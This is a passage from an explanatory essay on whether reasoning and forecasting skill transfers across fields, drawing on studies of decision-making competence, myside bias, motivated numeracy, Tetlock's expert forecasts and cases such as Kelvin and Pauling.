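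The total score is much more stable than the scores on single tasks. It correlated with itself at 0.50 over the eleven years, and at 0.33 after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. *Adult Decision Making Competence*, a summary by the UBC Sauder business school, reports that in the study that introduced the adult battery, the total correlated at 0.61 with a test of abstract pattern reasoning and at 0.50 with reading comprehension. Each task reflects a little of what all the tasks share and a lot that is specific to it, and these specific parts partly cancel out in the total. A person's record across many kinds of problem is therefore informative about their reasoning even where success on any one kind is not.

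Age also affects performance differently from task to task. In their review *Decision-Making Competence* (2020), Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff report that older adults are worse than younger ones at applying decision rules but better at ignoring sunk costs. They suggest that applying decision rules depends more on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which declines with age, while experience helps people ignore sunk costs.

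People who score higher on these hypothetical problems also tend to report fewer bad outcomes in their own lives. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, asked 360 people in Pittsburgh which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced in the past ten years. The higher-scoring half had experienced 24.8 percent of the outcomes that could have happened to them, compared with 32.3 percent for the lower-scoring half. Some gaps were large. For example, 3.4 percent of high scorers had been evicted from a rented home, compared with 23.6 percent of low scorers. Other gaps were reversed, and high scorers were more likely to have over $5,000 of credit card debt.

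Money probably explains much of this connection. Poorer people had lower scores and also faced harder choices with less to fall back on. Controlling for age and socio-economic status shrank the standardised effect from −0.26 to −0.15. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that a relationship remains after also controlling for intelligence, but it is modest and based on people's own accounts of their lives.

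### A rationality quotient

Stanovich, West and Toplak designed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) as a counterpart to the IQ test and published it in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). It has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. Some subtests cover probability and scientific reasoning, such as whether people allow for sample size or see the need for a control group. Others test whether people override a tempting first answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. Further subtests cover financial knowledge, superstition and belief in conspiracies.

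*The Rationality Quotient* describes rational thinking as a collection of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, according to a reader's detailed summary, Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017). On this view, teaching someone Bayes' rule should not make them more patient with money, and the book's authors did not expect to find a general factor of rationality. Yet people who did well on some parts of the book's test tended to do well on others. A short test made from the probability and scientific reasoning subtests correlated at 0.79 with the rest of the battery.

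The whole battery also correlated at 0.69 with a brief test of cognitive ability, and a shorter version correlated at 0.50 with students' college admission scores. Stanovich had long argued that intelligence tests miss rationality, and Ritchie, in his review of *The Rationality Quotient*, treats the higher figure as an embarrassment for that view: "So much for 'what intelligence tests miss'." At 0.69, the two measures share nearly half their variance, and Ritchie expects better measurement to raise the correlation. Stanovich and his coauthors reply that reading comprehension correlates about as strongly with IQ, and nobody concludes from this that dyslexia is a useless concept.

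Reasoning skill is probably partly general and partly specific to the task. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave rationality and intelligence tests to 331 people and used a model that separates underlying abilities from measurement error. They found a common ability behind some of the rationality tests but not all of them, and it correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence. This common ability left much of the skill on each test unexplained.

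There is less evidence that the CART predicts how people's lives go. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, list real-life failures, such as doctors choosing worse treatments, that research has linked to particular reasoning errors. But those links concern single components of the battery, not its total score. Neither battery tests reasoning within a field such as geology or contract law. Their problems need little specialist knowledge, so a high score shows that the physicist has one of the ingredients of good medical judgement, but not whether the physicist has the others.

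### When the question gives itself away

How strongly ability predicts good reasoning depends partly on how easily people can tell what is being tested. To study framing, researchers can give everyone two descriptions of the same choice, one in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of lives lost. An alert person may notice that the choices are equivalent and answer consistently. Researchers can also give each description to a different group and compare the groups' answers. Stanovich and West report that when each person sees only one version, framing effects, neglect of base rates and several other classic errors are "quite independent of intelligence".

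The CART's developers acknowledge that turning such tasks into tests for individuals may have raised their correlations with ability. Scattered Thoughts adds that anyone with relevant training can tell what most of the questions are testing, and that someone who can apply Bayes' rule to an obvious test item may not notice when to use it in everyday life. Similarly, the students who read about the fortress and then failed to solve the tumour problem did not notice that the story applied. Intelligent people are better at answering a question once they recognise what kind it is.

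### Confidence travels better than calibration

People who are confident on one test tend to be confident on others. Stankov's *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* (2018) describes a study in which people rated their confidence in their answers on five intelligence tests. The ratings formed a single broad factor, clearly separate from the factor for accuracy. Based on similar research, *Metacognition and self-concept* (2021) describes people's general self-confidence as "reliable, but not very accurate".

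Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so it changes from field to field if a person's accuracy changes and their confidence does not. Suppose a physicist is about 80 percent sure of every answer. If 90 percent of their physics answers are right, they are underconfident in physics by about 10 points. If 55 percent of their answers about cancer screening are right, they are overconfident there by about 25 points.

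*Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2023) reports such a reversal. Fifty-nine people answered three trick problems of the bat-and-ball type and ten general knowledge questions, and got about the same proportion of each right. On average, they overestimated their score on the trick problems (2.41 guessed, 1.86 actual) but underestimated it on general knowledge (5.92 guessed, 6.64 actual). Trick problems suggest a wrong answer that feels right, whereas people can tell when they have forgotten a capital city. Because these are group averages, the most overconfident people on one test could still have been the most overconfident on the other. The correlation of −0.03 over eleven years on the decision-making battery is more discouraging, although the two versions asked about different topics and the score did not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

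People's confidence is therefore fairly consistent across subjects, but good calibration on one subject is weak evidence of good calibration on another. A hospital can expect a confident physicist to be confident about scans too, whether or not the physicist knows anything about scans.

### Myside bias

People with high test scores make most reasoning errors at least somewhat less often. The main exception is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what one already believes. Stanovich and West call it "virtually independent of intelligence" in university samples. People who say they are willing to consider opposing views and change their minds do better on almost every other reasoning task, but *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews a series of studies in which they showed about as much myside bias as anyone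 else.

A typical study of myside bias asks people to write arguments for and against a position and counts how many more they write for their own side. Toplak and Stanovich tested 112 undergraduates this way on three public issues in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task and amount of post-secondary education* (2003). The students favoured their own side on every issue, but those with the strongest bias on one issue were no more biased than others on another. This suggests that myside bias depends more on a person's relationship with the topic than on a general tendency to be biased.

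The measurements are noisy, however, and noise makes real correlations look weaker. A bias score is the difference between two other scores, so it contains the errors of both. If its reliability on each issue were 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 between bias on two issues would appear as only 0.2, which a study of 112 people could easily miss. Later work makes it harder to attribute everything to noise. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) found that myside bias accounted for much of the variation in which false claims people believed, but had no reliable association with any of 15 individual traits, including cognitive reflection and open-mindedness. The researchers suggest that the bias may be specific to a domain or related to a trait they did not measure.

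Knowledge and education may help. The bias in Toplak and Stanovich's study was smaller among students in later years of university, even after allowing for cognitive ability. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (2026) found that students who knew more about the topic, and had better-developed beliefs about how science works, paid more balanced attention to the two sides and wrote more balanced arguments. Neither finding shows what caused the difference.

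Holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard is also sometimes reasonable. A doctor who doubts a study claiming that homeopathy cures cancer is right to rely on prior beliefs. To show that bias makes people reason badly, an experiment must use a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on what participants believed beforehand.

### Motivated numeracy

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, devised such a question. They asked 1,111 American adults what a table of results showed, not what was true in the world. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) illustrates the problem with these invented figures for gun control:

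| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

The table favours gun control, because crime fell in 25 percent of the cities with gun control and only 16 percent of those without. A reader who looks only at the largest number, 223, may wrongly conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues randomly gave each person one of four versions of the table. Two were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns and two were about a skin cream, and within each pair the researchers swapped the column headings to reverse the right answer. They also used a nine-question test to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

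The experiment tested two explanations for why people misread political evidence. If they misread it because they reason poorly, people who are good with numbers should disagree less along party lines. If they misread it to keep agreeing with their own group, people who are good with numbers might disagree more, because they would accept the easy, wrong interpretation when they liked it and use their skill to find the right one when they did not.

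Fifty-nine percent of people got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75 percent read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57 percent did so with the gun table. Party made no difference on the skin cream table, but on the gun table, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. The gap was 25 points for less numerate partisans. Higher numeracy therefore seemed to make people more partisan, but this finding was not very secure, because the 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

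The finding that numerate people are more prone to politically motivated reasoning has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent replication that succeeded, six that failed and three with mixed results. The success was an Australian study of climate change by Nurse and Grant (2019), *I'll See It When I Believe It*. Whether a replication succeeded can be disputed, though. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, say they reproduced the effect in 746 Western Europeans reading about immigration, but they found no greater polarisation among the highly numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues count the study as a failure.

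After early replications failed, Kahan and a co-author replied that small convenience samples might not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore registered their plan in advance, confirmed with one of the original researchers that their sampling was adequate, and tested 2,355 Americans on five topics using the original numbers. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, so the bias was real. But numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the pattern leaned in the opposite direction from Kahan's, with a 19-point bias in the less numerate half and a 2-point bias in the more numerate half, although this difference could be due to chance.

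*Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), another recent test, is less decisive. More numerate people were better at identifying what two fictitious studies showed, but numeracy had no significant effect on how much their attitudes swayed their interpretations. In their own analysis, the researchers found the second result inconclusive.

### Able and partisan

Together these experiments suggest that general ability helps people find the right answer when they are trying to find it, but protects them poorly against bias on topics they care about. Ability still helps on those topics. In the largest study, numerate people were more likely than less numerate people to read a table correctly when its result was unwelcome. But the gap between the answers of people with opposite politics was about as large among numerate people as among less numerate people. If a scan once caught a tumour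 in the physicist's relative, the hospital has no good reason to expect the physicist to read the survival figures impartially just because they are talented.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is strong for total scores across many problems, where many studies find substantial correlations. It is much weaker for predicting performance on one task from performance on another. The evidence for the second half is moderate. Many studies fail to find that clever people are less biased, but they rely heavily on students, American politics and noisy bias scores, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The stronger claim, that ability makes partisans more biased, now has little support.

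## Forecasting accuracy inside and outside a person's specialty

Forecasting can show how well a specialist's judgement holds up in another field. Tests of decision-making and rationality can't, because their problems need little specialist knowledge. An economist, an epidemiologist and a specialist on the Middle East can each state probabilities for events in all three fields. Because each event either happens or doesn't, one scoring rule covers every answer, and no examiner has to decide who reasoned best. Nobody can look up the answers in advance. The method also works for AI models, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) discusses a July report by the Forecasting Research Institute that these models have reached parity with the best human forecasters.

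Some questions are harder than others, which would distort a comparison between fields. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, a review of ways to identify good forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe a common remedy. Researchers take a person's Brier score on a question, subtract the group's average score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an election question has an average score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and a question about a border has an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Someone who scores 0.20 on the first and 0.03 on the second did one standard deviation better than the group average on both.

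Such a score gives a person's rank but not their level. It also mixes knowledge with reasoning, since people can forecast well by weighing evidence well or by having more of it. And it only covers questions that close soon enough to score.

### Tetlock's experts

The best-known study of this kind is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to state probabilities for events, mostly over the next one to five years. Some questions fell within a person's specialty and others outside it, so a specialist on the Soviet Union might also make forecasts about Canada. The questions included whether a leader would lose office, whether a government would change a policy and how an economy would perform.

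The specialists had little advantage on their own subjects. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a later paper from the same project, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that experts in their own domains "struggled to out-perform trespassers from other fields". The experts also had trouble beating a simple rule that past rates would continue when they forecast leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators. Tetlock and colleagues say the study does not support some commentators' conclusion that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

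On average, experts were about as accurate outside their specialty as inside it, but this doesn't show whether the same people did well in both. Atanasov and Himmelstein tabulate two correlations from Tetlock's book that address this. The correlation between experts' scores inside and outside their specialty was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Experts who were well calibrated in their own field tended to be well calibrated elsewhere, with many exceptions.

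Calibration might carry over better because it depends on general habits, such as avoiding extreme probabilities, while discrimination requires knowledge of the subject. But the difference between 0.39 and 0.31 is small, and it may exist only because Tetlock measured discrimination less reliably.

Other results from the study are consistent with a role for general habits. Experts who used more phrases like "however" and "on the other hand" when explaining their forecasts were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37), while experts in demand with the media and governments were more overconfident (0.33). How relevant people thought their expertise was to the questions had almost no relation to their calibration (0.09). Tetlock also found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea (0.35). In a later tournament with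 volunteers, the correlation between this thinking style and accuracy was only 0.09, and in the opposite direction.

These figures compare accuracy in closely related fields. Someone who moves from Soviet to Canadian politics still deals with elections, budgets and ministers, and answers in the same form. Physics and cancer screening have much less in common, so the correlation between accuracy in those two fields could be well below 0.39. However, Tetlock's participants were all professionals, so restriction of range may have lowered the correlation he measured.

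### How much is luck

A correlation of 0.39 could mean that forecasting skill only partly carries over, or that it carries over well but the scores depend a lot on luck. To tell which, we need to know how reliable forecasting scores are.

Some of the figures come from Tetlock's later work with the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. Others come from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later tournament run by the same agency. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) analyses the later tournament, and Atanasov and Himmelstein bring together the results from both.

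| Forecasters | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 515 people in the Good Judgment Project | Brier scores on two random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
| 547 paid online workers, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | Brier scores on two sets of questions | 0.54 |
| Good Judgment Project | Accuracy rank in seasons 3 and 4 | 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project | Accuracy rank in seasons 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
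| 326 people recruited on the web, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | Brier scores on two sets of 94 questions | 0.36 |
| Good Judgment Project prediction markets | Rank by earnings in successive seasons | 0.18 to 0.25 |

These comparisons measure somewhat different things. When researchers split one person's questions at random, the two scores differ mainly because of luck. Scores from different seasons may also differ because people improve, lose interest or face a different mix of questions. The 0.36 comes from a sample that included anyone with at least five forecasts, and a score based on so few forecasts is mostly luck.

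Longer records are more reliable. In the comparison that gave 0.75, each half contained about 21 questions on average. By a standard formula, doubling the length of a test raises its reliability from r to 2r/(1 + r), so the full record of about 43 questions would have a reliability of about 0.86.

We can apply Spearman's correction to Tetlock's figures by dividing the observed correlation by the reliability of the scores, assuming that scores inside and outside the specialty are equally reliable.

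| Assumed reliability | Calibration, corrected from 0.39 | Discrimination, corrected from 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

If the scores had a reliability of 0.75, people's underlying calibration inside and outside their specialty would be only moderately correlated, but at 0.44 the correlation would be nearly perfect. The calibration figure for a reliability of 0.36 is above 1, so either Tetlock's scores were more reliable than that or chance errors in the figures made the result too high.

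All four reliabilities come from other studies and are a poor match for Tetlock's data. The forecasters in those later studies were mostly volunteers or online workers, and they answered different questions from Tetlock's professionals. The reliabilities are also for overall accuracy, whereas Tetlock's correlations are for calibration and discrimination separately. The true cross-domain correlation could therefore lie anywhere in a wide range.

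Still, the raw correlation of 0.39 is about as high as the correlations between successive seasons of the same tournament, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that most of an expert's skill disappears outside their specialty.

### What a correlation of 0.39 predicts

A hospital has to use the raw correlation, because correcting for unreliability doesn't make anyone's record more informative. A forecaster who is two standard deviations above average in their own field is in roughly the top 2 percent. The Good Judgment Project used about the same cutoff to name its superforecasters each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

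If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between fields is 0.39, a forecaster whose calibration score is two standard deviations above average in their specialty has an expected score outside it of 0.39 × 2 = 0.78 standard deviations above average, or about the 78th percentile. The standard deviation around that expectation is √(1 − 0.39²) ≈ 0.92, so the prediction is almost as uncertain as it would be for a random person. The forecaster has about a 20 percent chance of being below average in the new field. Their chance of being at least two standard deviations above average again is about 9 percent, compared with about 2 percent for a random person. For discrimination, where the correlation is 0.31, the expected position is the 73rd percentile.

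Forecasters with outstanding scores have usually been lucky as well as good, so we should expect their scores to fall somewhat even if they never leave their field. If the reliability is 0.75, their next score on familiar questions should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, or the 93rd percentile. If the reliability is 0.44, that score should be about 0.88 standard deviations above average, or the 81st percentile, which is hardly better than the score predicted for an unfamiliar field.

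A strong record in another field is a reasonable way to shortlist people when nothing better is available. It is more useful for choosing a team of twenty than a single adviser, because each disappointing choice matters less in a large team. But the 78th percentile only ranks a person against others, so the hospital would still need to know how accurately that person judges cancer screening.

### Which abilities predict accuracy

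Part of what good forecasters carry from one subject to another is how they work. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and other measures from 16 papers. The selection below has the signs arranged so that a positive number means better accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Making small revisions to a forecast rather than large ones | 0.45 to 0.49 |
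| Giving probabilities that fit together logically | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Revising forecasts often | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Completing number series | 0.15 to 0.34 |
| Cognitive reflection (resisting a tempting wrong answer) | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Level of education | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Citations of the forecaster's academic work (h-index) | 0.00 to 0.15 |

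Knowledge and credentials rank lowest among the predictors of accuracy, although most of the questions were about politics and world events. Forecasters could read about a question before answering it, which reduces the advantage of people who already knew the subject, so the low ranking doesn't show that knowledge is useless. Revising a forecast often, like timing it well, may help less when the evidence is fixed.

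The Forecasting Research Institute has used findings like these to build a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with some real forecasting questions. Tournaments need about a hundred questions and most of a year to identify superforecasters. Himmelstein and colleagues report in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that the one-hour test explains 75 percent of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. Sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability correctly given new evidence) predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

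A classic Bayesian task uses two bags of coloured chips, one 70 percent red and the other 30 percent red. Someone picks a bag at random, draws a red chip, puts it back and draws another red one. The chance that this is the mostly red bag is 50 percent at the start, 70 percent after the first draw and 84 percent after the second (0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)). A forecaster does something similar when a poll or a troop movement makes an event more likely. Another task tests for denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a bigger chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1.

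Explaining 75 percent of the variance corresponds to a very high correlation, about 0.87. It is this high partly because the test itself includes forecasting questions. In an earlier version, the whole test explained more than 60 percent of the variance and the reasoning tasks alone about 40 percent, according to *Telling the Future*, a newsletter by a participant in the Good Judgment Project. No test can be expected to explain the part of a score that is due to luck, so the 75 percent figure also implies that the accuracy scores were much more reliable than most of those in the earlier tournaments, unless the researchers adjusted the figure for noise.

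The test is worse at identifying the best forecasters. The top 20 percent of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters, but a third of superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile. *Telling the Future* notes that the earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. These tasks may not measure what separates excellent forecasters from competent ones.

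*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's pilot study, in which 170 people each answered 15 questions about economics, politics and popular entertainment. Every question was about the future value of something people could follow over time, and the researchers chose topics that laypeople could understand. The reasoning tasks included the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery. Merkle and colleagues also used a statistical model that gives each person a single number for proficiency across all the tasks. They call the assumption behind it "surely incorrect", since people have different strengths, but find it useful for predicting accuracy. The result is good evidence of a skill that applies to many questions requiring little background, but the study did not test reasoning in specialist fields, so it remains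 unclear how far that skill extends to contract law or oncology.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists have also tried forecasting results in their own field. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 100 projects from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict a study's results before they are known. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. The platform has invited predictions on subjects as varied as cash grants in Iraq, tax exemptions in Papua New Guinea and small changes to the pages of an online shop.

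DellaVigna and Vivalt found a "substantial" correlation between people's forecasting accuracy on one study and on others, and identified a group they call superforecasters. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the study's own field did not improve accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate. A panel of motivated people who made repeated forecasts was more accurate than other forecasters. Repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone doesn't explain the panel's accuracy.

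The more than 4,700 forecasters made only about eleven forecasts each on average. Such short records are noisy, which makes a substantial correlation more impressive. But part of the correlation may come from a habit of predicting small effects. People overestimated the treatments' effects on average, so anyone with this habit would have an advantage across studies without knowing anything special about Iraq or online shopping. The habit is a useful skill, much like the sensitivity to base rates in the Forecasting Proficiency Test, but it wouldn't help in a field where people typically underestimate effects.

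*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) also found, in an earlier experiment, no benefit from field expertise. In it, 208 academics forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 incentives, such as payment or comparison with others. The average of their forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the results, but academics with more citations, higher rank, more experience or a more relevant field were no more accurate than the rest.

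These studies compare experts with other well-informed people, most of them academics, on questions that include a description of the experiment. They suggest that an economist can predict the results of a psychology experiment about as well as a psychologist can, but not that just anyone can.

### Where specialists do better

Specialist knowledge has helped on some subjects. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters about changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last outcomes weren't known until 2022. One set of questions covered which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, and another covered which national borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because change was uncommon but not extremely rare, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance. Specialists were people who had postgraduate training in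 a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity.

Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. On topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts, accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened. Specialists probably did better on nuclear weapons because building a bomb takes years of visible preparation, and they know how to interpret evidence such as centrifuges and reactors. Borders may depend more on political crises that nobody foresees.

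An expert can also appear perceptive by warning of every possible danger. Tetlock and colleagues point out that specialists have a professional incentive to exaggerate the dangers they study, since it makes their work seem more important. A specialist who gives every country a high chance of acquiring nuclear weapons will be right about the few that do and wrong about all the others. The nuclear specialists still scored better under a rule that counts the false alarms as well as the correct warnings.

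The specialists' advantage depended on how events turned out, however. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, and found that the advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022 but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The samples were also small, the forecasters had little time to think, and the researchers considered their measures of expertise inadequate. The result shows that specialist knowledge can help with forecasts over 25 years, but gives little indication of how often it does.

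Technology may be another exception. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* suggests that domain knowledge could significantly improve forecasts in complex fields such as machine learning. The best test comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity over the rest of the century, as well as many nearer events that could be used to compare their accuracy. The online reference Longterm Wiki reports that domain experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI progress that later occurred, compared with 9.7 percent for superforecasters.

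Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. If an event happens, a forecast of 24.6 percent gets a Brier score of about 0.57 and a forecast of 9.7 percent gets about 0.82, compared with 0.25 for a coin-flip forecast of 50 percent (lower is better). Superforecasters often do well by assuming that things will change slowly, which works for questions about borders and leaders but worked badly for AI in these years.

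This comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only outcomes that occurred, which favours whichever group expected more progress of every kind, including kinds that never came. The AI outcomes also shared a cause, the rapid improvement of the models, so getting several of them right shows less skill than getting several unrelated questions right. Across all the near-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

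### Why short-run accuracy did not settle long-run risk

The two groups disagreed much more about the end of the century. According to Longterm Wiki, the median domain expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. The participants debated these questions at length, but their views barely converged. Neither view was linked to better accuracy on the near-term questions, so that accuracy could not resolve the disagreement.

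One reason is that both views predict nearly the same thing for the next few years. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a risk that is the same every year and independent between years:

risk over T years = 1 − (1 − annual risk)^T

A constant annual risk of 1 percent, for example, adds up to 63 percent over a century. By the same formula, the expert's total risk of 3 percent over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 0.039 percent a year, and the superforecaster's total of 0.38 percent is about 0.005 percent a year. The expert would then give humanity a 99.88 percent chance of surviving the first three years, and the superforecaster would give it 99.99 percent. Three years of survival therefore favour the superforecaster by a factor of about 1.001, which is practically no evidence. The evidence is even weaker if most of the risk lies later in the century.

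Waiting until 2100 will hardly make it easier to judge forecasts of human extinction by that date. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3 percent will receive a Brier score of 0.0009, and a forecast of 0.38 percent will receive about 0.00001. Both scores are excellent, and neither shows what the risk was.

The forecasts of AI progress are more informative, but they bear on only one part of the argument, whether extremely powerful AI will arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a domain expert sees a 60 percent chance of such AI this century and a 5 percent chance that it would then cause extinction, for a combined risk of 3 percent. A superforecaster who says 38 percent and 1 percent gets 0.38 percent. If rapid progress convinced the superforecaster that powerful AI was certain, their estimate would rise to 1 percent. That is still only a third of the expert's, because the two disagree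 mostly about what the technology would do once it existed, which few near-term questions test.

Forecasting skill may also change with the time horizon. In Tetlock's original study, people's results on short-term and long-term questions correlated at 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. These correlations are respectable, but they come from ordinary political and economic events, most of which Tetlock could score within about fifteen years of the first forecasts. They are only weak evidence that anyone's estimate of an unprecedented event decades away can be trusted.

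Researchers sometimes score forecasts on unresolved questions by their distance from the crowd's average. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study of 175 people in which this distance on some questions correlated at 0.44 with actual error on others. The method works because crowds are usually more accurate than most of their members, but it would be circular here, since the disagreement is about whether the typical forecaster is too complacent or too alarmed. Crowds can also be biased. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis, published in October 2026, of about a million resolved questions and contracts. In that analysis, collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

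Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing camps agree in advance on bets about questions that divide them. Suppose one camp gives a 60 percent chance to a serious loss of control over an AI system within three years, and the other gives it 10 percent. If it happens, the evidence favours the first camp by six to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 90 to 40, or a little over two to one. Such bets would work better than general accuracy scores if the camps could find the right questions, but this is difficult because people who disagree about 2100 may agree about the next few years.

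## Eminent scientists who erred outside their field

People who doubt that reasoning skill transfers between fields often point to great scientists who believed strange things. A few examples can't show how common such failures are, but a reader can follow the argument in a single case and find the step that went wrong.

### Kelvin on the age of the Earth

Many nineteenth-century geologists put no limit on the age of the Earth. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought this unscientific and calculated an age from the flow of heat. He assumed that the Earth began molten, at one temperature throughout, and had cooled from the surface ever since. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to a roast turkey in a freezer. As the cold outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so the steepness today gives the age:

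age = (initial temperature / temperature gradient)² / (π × diffusivity)

Kelvin used an initial temperature of about 3,900 °C and a gradient (how fast the temperature rises with depth) of about 36 °C per kilometre. With a diffusivity (a measure of how quickly heat spreads through rock) of 37 square metres a year, the Earth's age comes to about 100 million years. To allow for uncertainty, Kelvin gave a range of 24 to 400 million years. The real age is about 4.5 billion years.

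Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age was a valid argument with a false premise. He assumed that the Earth was rigid all the way through, so that heat could escape only by conduction. In 1894 his former assistant John Perry, an engineer, saw that if the interior flows, even very slowly, it keeps carrying heat up to the base of the crust and the temperature gradient stays steep. With a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-stirred fluid, the measured gradient fits any age up to two or three billion years. Better measurements would not have corrected Kelvin's result, since his method still gives less than 100 million years with modern values. Including radioactive heat, whose omission is the usual explanation of the mistake, would barely have changed the result either, because in 100 million years conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 kilometres or so, which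 hold about 5 percent of the mantle's volume.

Kelvin dismissed Perry's argument in private, and Perry published it in 1895. Kelvin did have evidence for rigidity, because the Earth's tides showed that the outer mantle was as stiff as steel. But he also liked to show people a jar in which corks rose through a layer of cobbler's wax over a year while bullets sank through it. The wax behaved like a solid over minutes but flowed over months. Perry reminded him of this demonstration, and American Scientist concludes that Kelvin "completely missed the point".

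Kelvin's mistake in estimating the Earth's age concerned heat flow, his own subject, though people often describe it as a physicist's blunder in geology. It took someone with similar training to find the mistake. Geologists had reason to think his estimate was wrong, but most of them couldn't follow the argument well enough to identify the faulty premise.

### Pauling on vitamin C

Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for explaining the chemical bond. He later claimed that a gram of vitamin C a day reduces the incidence of colds by 45 percent, and that larger doses prolong the lives of cancer patients. *Nobelists Gone Wild*, by Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, traces his enthusiasm to 1941, when he credited vitamin supplements with controlling a kidney disease, although he had also switched to a low-protein, salt-free diet. Kean dates it to 1965 in the podcast episode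 *The Nobel Disease* (2025), saying that Pauling took vitamin C at a doctor's suggestion and reported feeling better. In both accounts, he inferred that a treatment worked because he felt better after taking it.

The cancer claim had more evidence behind it. In 1976, Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported on 100 terminal patients who received ten grams of vitamin C a day, first intravenously and then by mouth. These patients survived 4.2 times as long as about 1,000 others who had received none, according to *Why Vitamin C Could Be an Excellent Complementary Remedy to Conventional Therapies*. But Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that the two groups were not matched for the stage of the cancer or for how well the patients could function. If the treated patients began treatment at an earlier stage, they would have lived longer after it began even if the vitamin had no effect. The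 physicist made a similar mistake about the scan.

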